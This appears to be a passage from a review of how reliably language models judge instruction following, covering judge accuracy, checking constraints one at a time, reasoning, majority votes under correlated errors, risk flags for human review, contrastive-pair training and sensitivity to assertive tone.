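GPT-4o is a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, yet it did little better than guessing on the hard set. Even the easy set leaves out the constraints that all four judges agreed on at first, so everyday accuracy should be higher than in either column. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so a judge that always matched people would score only about 85%. Gemini-3-Pro may be close to the limit of what this test can measure.

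GPT-4o did especially badly on the order of items, with 61% accuracy across both sets, while gpt-oss-120b reached 95%. GPT-4-Turbo had the same weakness in the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues.

Simple accuracy can make judges look better than they are. In MCJudgeBench, a judge that marked everything as met would be right 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting on the benchmark. Only three beat that figure, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

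The judges were still more useful than one that marks everything as met, which would have an F1 of about 0.31, averaged equally over the three labels (met, partly met and not met). The real judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest. They found some of the violations but also raised false alarms.

### Checking one constraint at a time

In IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench, the judge went through the whole checklist in one response. Pan and colleagues compared this with asking about each constraint in a separate prompt, using a sample of constraints from both their sets. These are the balanced accuracies:

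| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One constraint, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One constraint, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

When judges gave reasons for their verdicts, checking each item in a separate prompt added 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 7 for Qwen2.5-32B. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge given a long list is more likely to overlook an item or let one verdict affect another.

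The comparison is biased toward separate prompts, however. The sample includes only constraints on which judges disagreed when they saw the whole checklist, and the easy set's labels are the verdicts that judges agreed on when they saw one constraint at a time. Separate prompts also did better on the hard set, where the labels came from a different procedure, so their advantage is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

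The method also made different judges agree more. Three judges checked the same responses from a small model. With the whole checklist and no reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as met, and GPT-4o marked 80%. With separate prompts and reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point gap could still change how a model compares with other models if different judges scored them.

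If the judge checks each constraint separately, an instruction with five constraints takes five prompts instead of one, and each prompt contains the full response. A developer could send fewer prompts by checking word counts and formats with code and leaving only the remaining constraints to the judge.

### Reasoning before answering

When Wen and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of two judges, GLM-4.6's tau with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, equivalent to accuracy falling from 71% to 64%. Qwen-3-32B's tau with a checklist fell only from 0.285 to 0.253. In pairwise comparison, tau fell by about 0.02 for both judges.

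Older studies found the opposite. On LLMBar, GPT-4 did worse when it wrote an explanation before choosing, and Jeong and colleagues found the same for four of their six judges, including GPT-4o, which fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. Those judges wrote a brief explanation while comparing two responses, one of which was designed to mislead. GLM-4.6 reasoned at length about listed constraints, which is a more clearly defined task.

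Reasoning can also make verdicts less stable. In MCJudgeBench, it improved average F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. But when they ran each judge five times with random sampling, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 14% of constraints with reasoning and 3% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.2 also became less stable with reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more stable.

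### Repeated votes and panels

Taking a majority vote over several runs should help if a judge's verdict varies between runs. With a checklist, GLM-4.6's tau rose from 0.422 with one run to 0.460 with three and 0.484 with five. Seven runs gave the same result as five, and nine gave a slightly lower one. In pairwise comparison, its tau rose from 0.270 with one run to 0.304 with seven, the highest it reached. Voting raised Qwen-3-32B's tau by only 0.01 with a checklist and by at most 0.04 without one.

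Voting can correct only errors that change from run to run. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated runs, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judge always repeats its mistakes. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models.

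Repeated votes improve a judge's accuracy less when its errors are correlated. A statistical model of this effect gives each pair its own probability that the judge will be right, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's overall accuracy, ρ is the error correlation, and s = 1/ρ − 1. For a judge with 70% accuracy, taking the majority of five independent votes would raise accuracy to 84%. With a correlation of 0.7, five votes raise it only to about 71%, because the judge is nearly always right on some pairs and nearly always wrong on others.

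The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had an accuracy of 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with five. Qwen3-4B reached 61.7% with one vote, and running it once should take less compute than running the smaller model five times.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues also had two judges debate. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy after debating, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The program counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for response A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the apparent gains from debate may be artifacts.

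When judges disagree, having stronger models review their arguments can make the verdict more accurate. On 506 human-labeled constraints, Pan and colleagues' four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. Having two stronger models read the judges' arguments, and accepting a verdict only if both models agreed, raised that second figure to 85.4%.

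### Flagging verdicts for people to check

A panel can also show which verdicts need a human check. Disagreement is one warning sign, but it misses the mistakes that judges share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, therefore combine three signals, none of which needs human labels:

- how uncertain the panel is overall (u)
- how uncertain individual judges are, and how far each departs from what the others' verdicts predict (c)
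- how much the panel's verdicts shift when the responses swap places or the judging criteria change (s)

Each signal is a percentile, from 0 to 1, relative to other items. The combined risk is

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)).

On one LLMBar pair, the panel chose the wrong output by three votes to two. Its signals were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gave a risk of 0.79. In a chatbot comparison from another dataset, every judge chose the wrong response. Because they all agreed, measuring disagreement alone would not have flagged the error, but their verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the responses, which raised the risk to 0.97.

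On LLMBar, the panel of five judges was wrong on 37% of pairs overall and on 24% of the half with the lowest risk. The best simpler measure left 27% wrong in that half, but each trial used only 83 test pairs, so the difference is about one pair. A developer who accepted the low-risk half without checking would still get about one verdict in four wrong. GLM-5.1 alone was wrong on only 10% of the whole benchmark, so flagging risky verdicts makes more sense once the judges are already good.

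### Training on contrasting pairs

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, improved a small judge of single responses by also training it to compare pairs. They started with responses labeled as meeting or failing a criterion. For each one, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second response to the same request that should get the opposite label but otherwise differ as little as possible. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B both to judge single responses and to pick the response in each pair that met the criterion.

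Training on close pairs of responses is meant to show the judge which difference matters. Two responses to different requests differ in too many ways for their labels to show this. Ordinary training on single responses raised the judge's average F1 over both labels by 13.4 points, from 74.5 to 87.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the pairs raised it another 2.5 points, to 90.4.

The best untrained commercial judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6, but it had not been given examples of how these datasets apply their criteria. The six criteria include hallucination, safety and correct tool use, and none is a formatting constraint. The researchers also trained a separate version of the judge for each criterion. Separate versions suit a company that checks the same rule every day, but a judge of instruction following has to handle constraints it was not trained on.

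### Tests against an assertive tone

Some of these remedies have faced polished violating responses, but none of the studies isolated the effect of tone:

| Remedy | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Rules, criteria, reference answers and PRePair | LLMBar's polished violating outputs, which also differ in content |
| Checklist scoring | None on IF-RewardBench, which excludes pairs that differ greatly in style |
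| Separate prompts for each constraint | Ordinary responses with no change of tone |
| Votes and panels | LLMBar's polished outputs |
| Risk flags | LLMBar's polished outputs, with changes to response order and judging criteria |
| Training on contrasting pairs | No test of tone |

MCJudgeBench does include rewritten responses, but Lee and colleagues avoided changes of style because these could affect whether a response met its constraints.

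Telling the judge to check each constraint was not enough to keep pairwise comparison reliable on IFEval-TweakSet. Tone is less likely to sway the judge when it answers a separate yes-or-no question about each constraint, since a confident sentence has no obvious bearing on whether a response is in double quotes. Tone could matter more for constraints on style or content, which take more judgment to check.

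Voting would help little if tone misled the judge the same way on every run. Risk flags could also miss the error, because a judge that prefers the assertive response may prefer it in either order. Training on contrasting pairs could address tone directly if some pairs set an assertive violating response against a plain compliant one, and others set a plain violating response against an assertive compliant one. Without the second group, the judge might learn to reject assertive responses.
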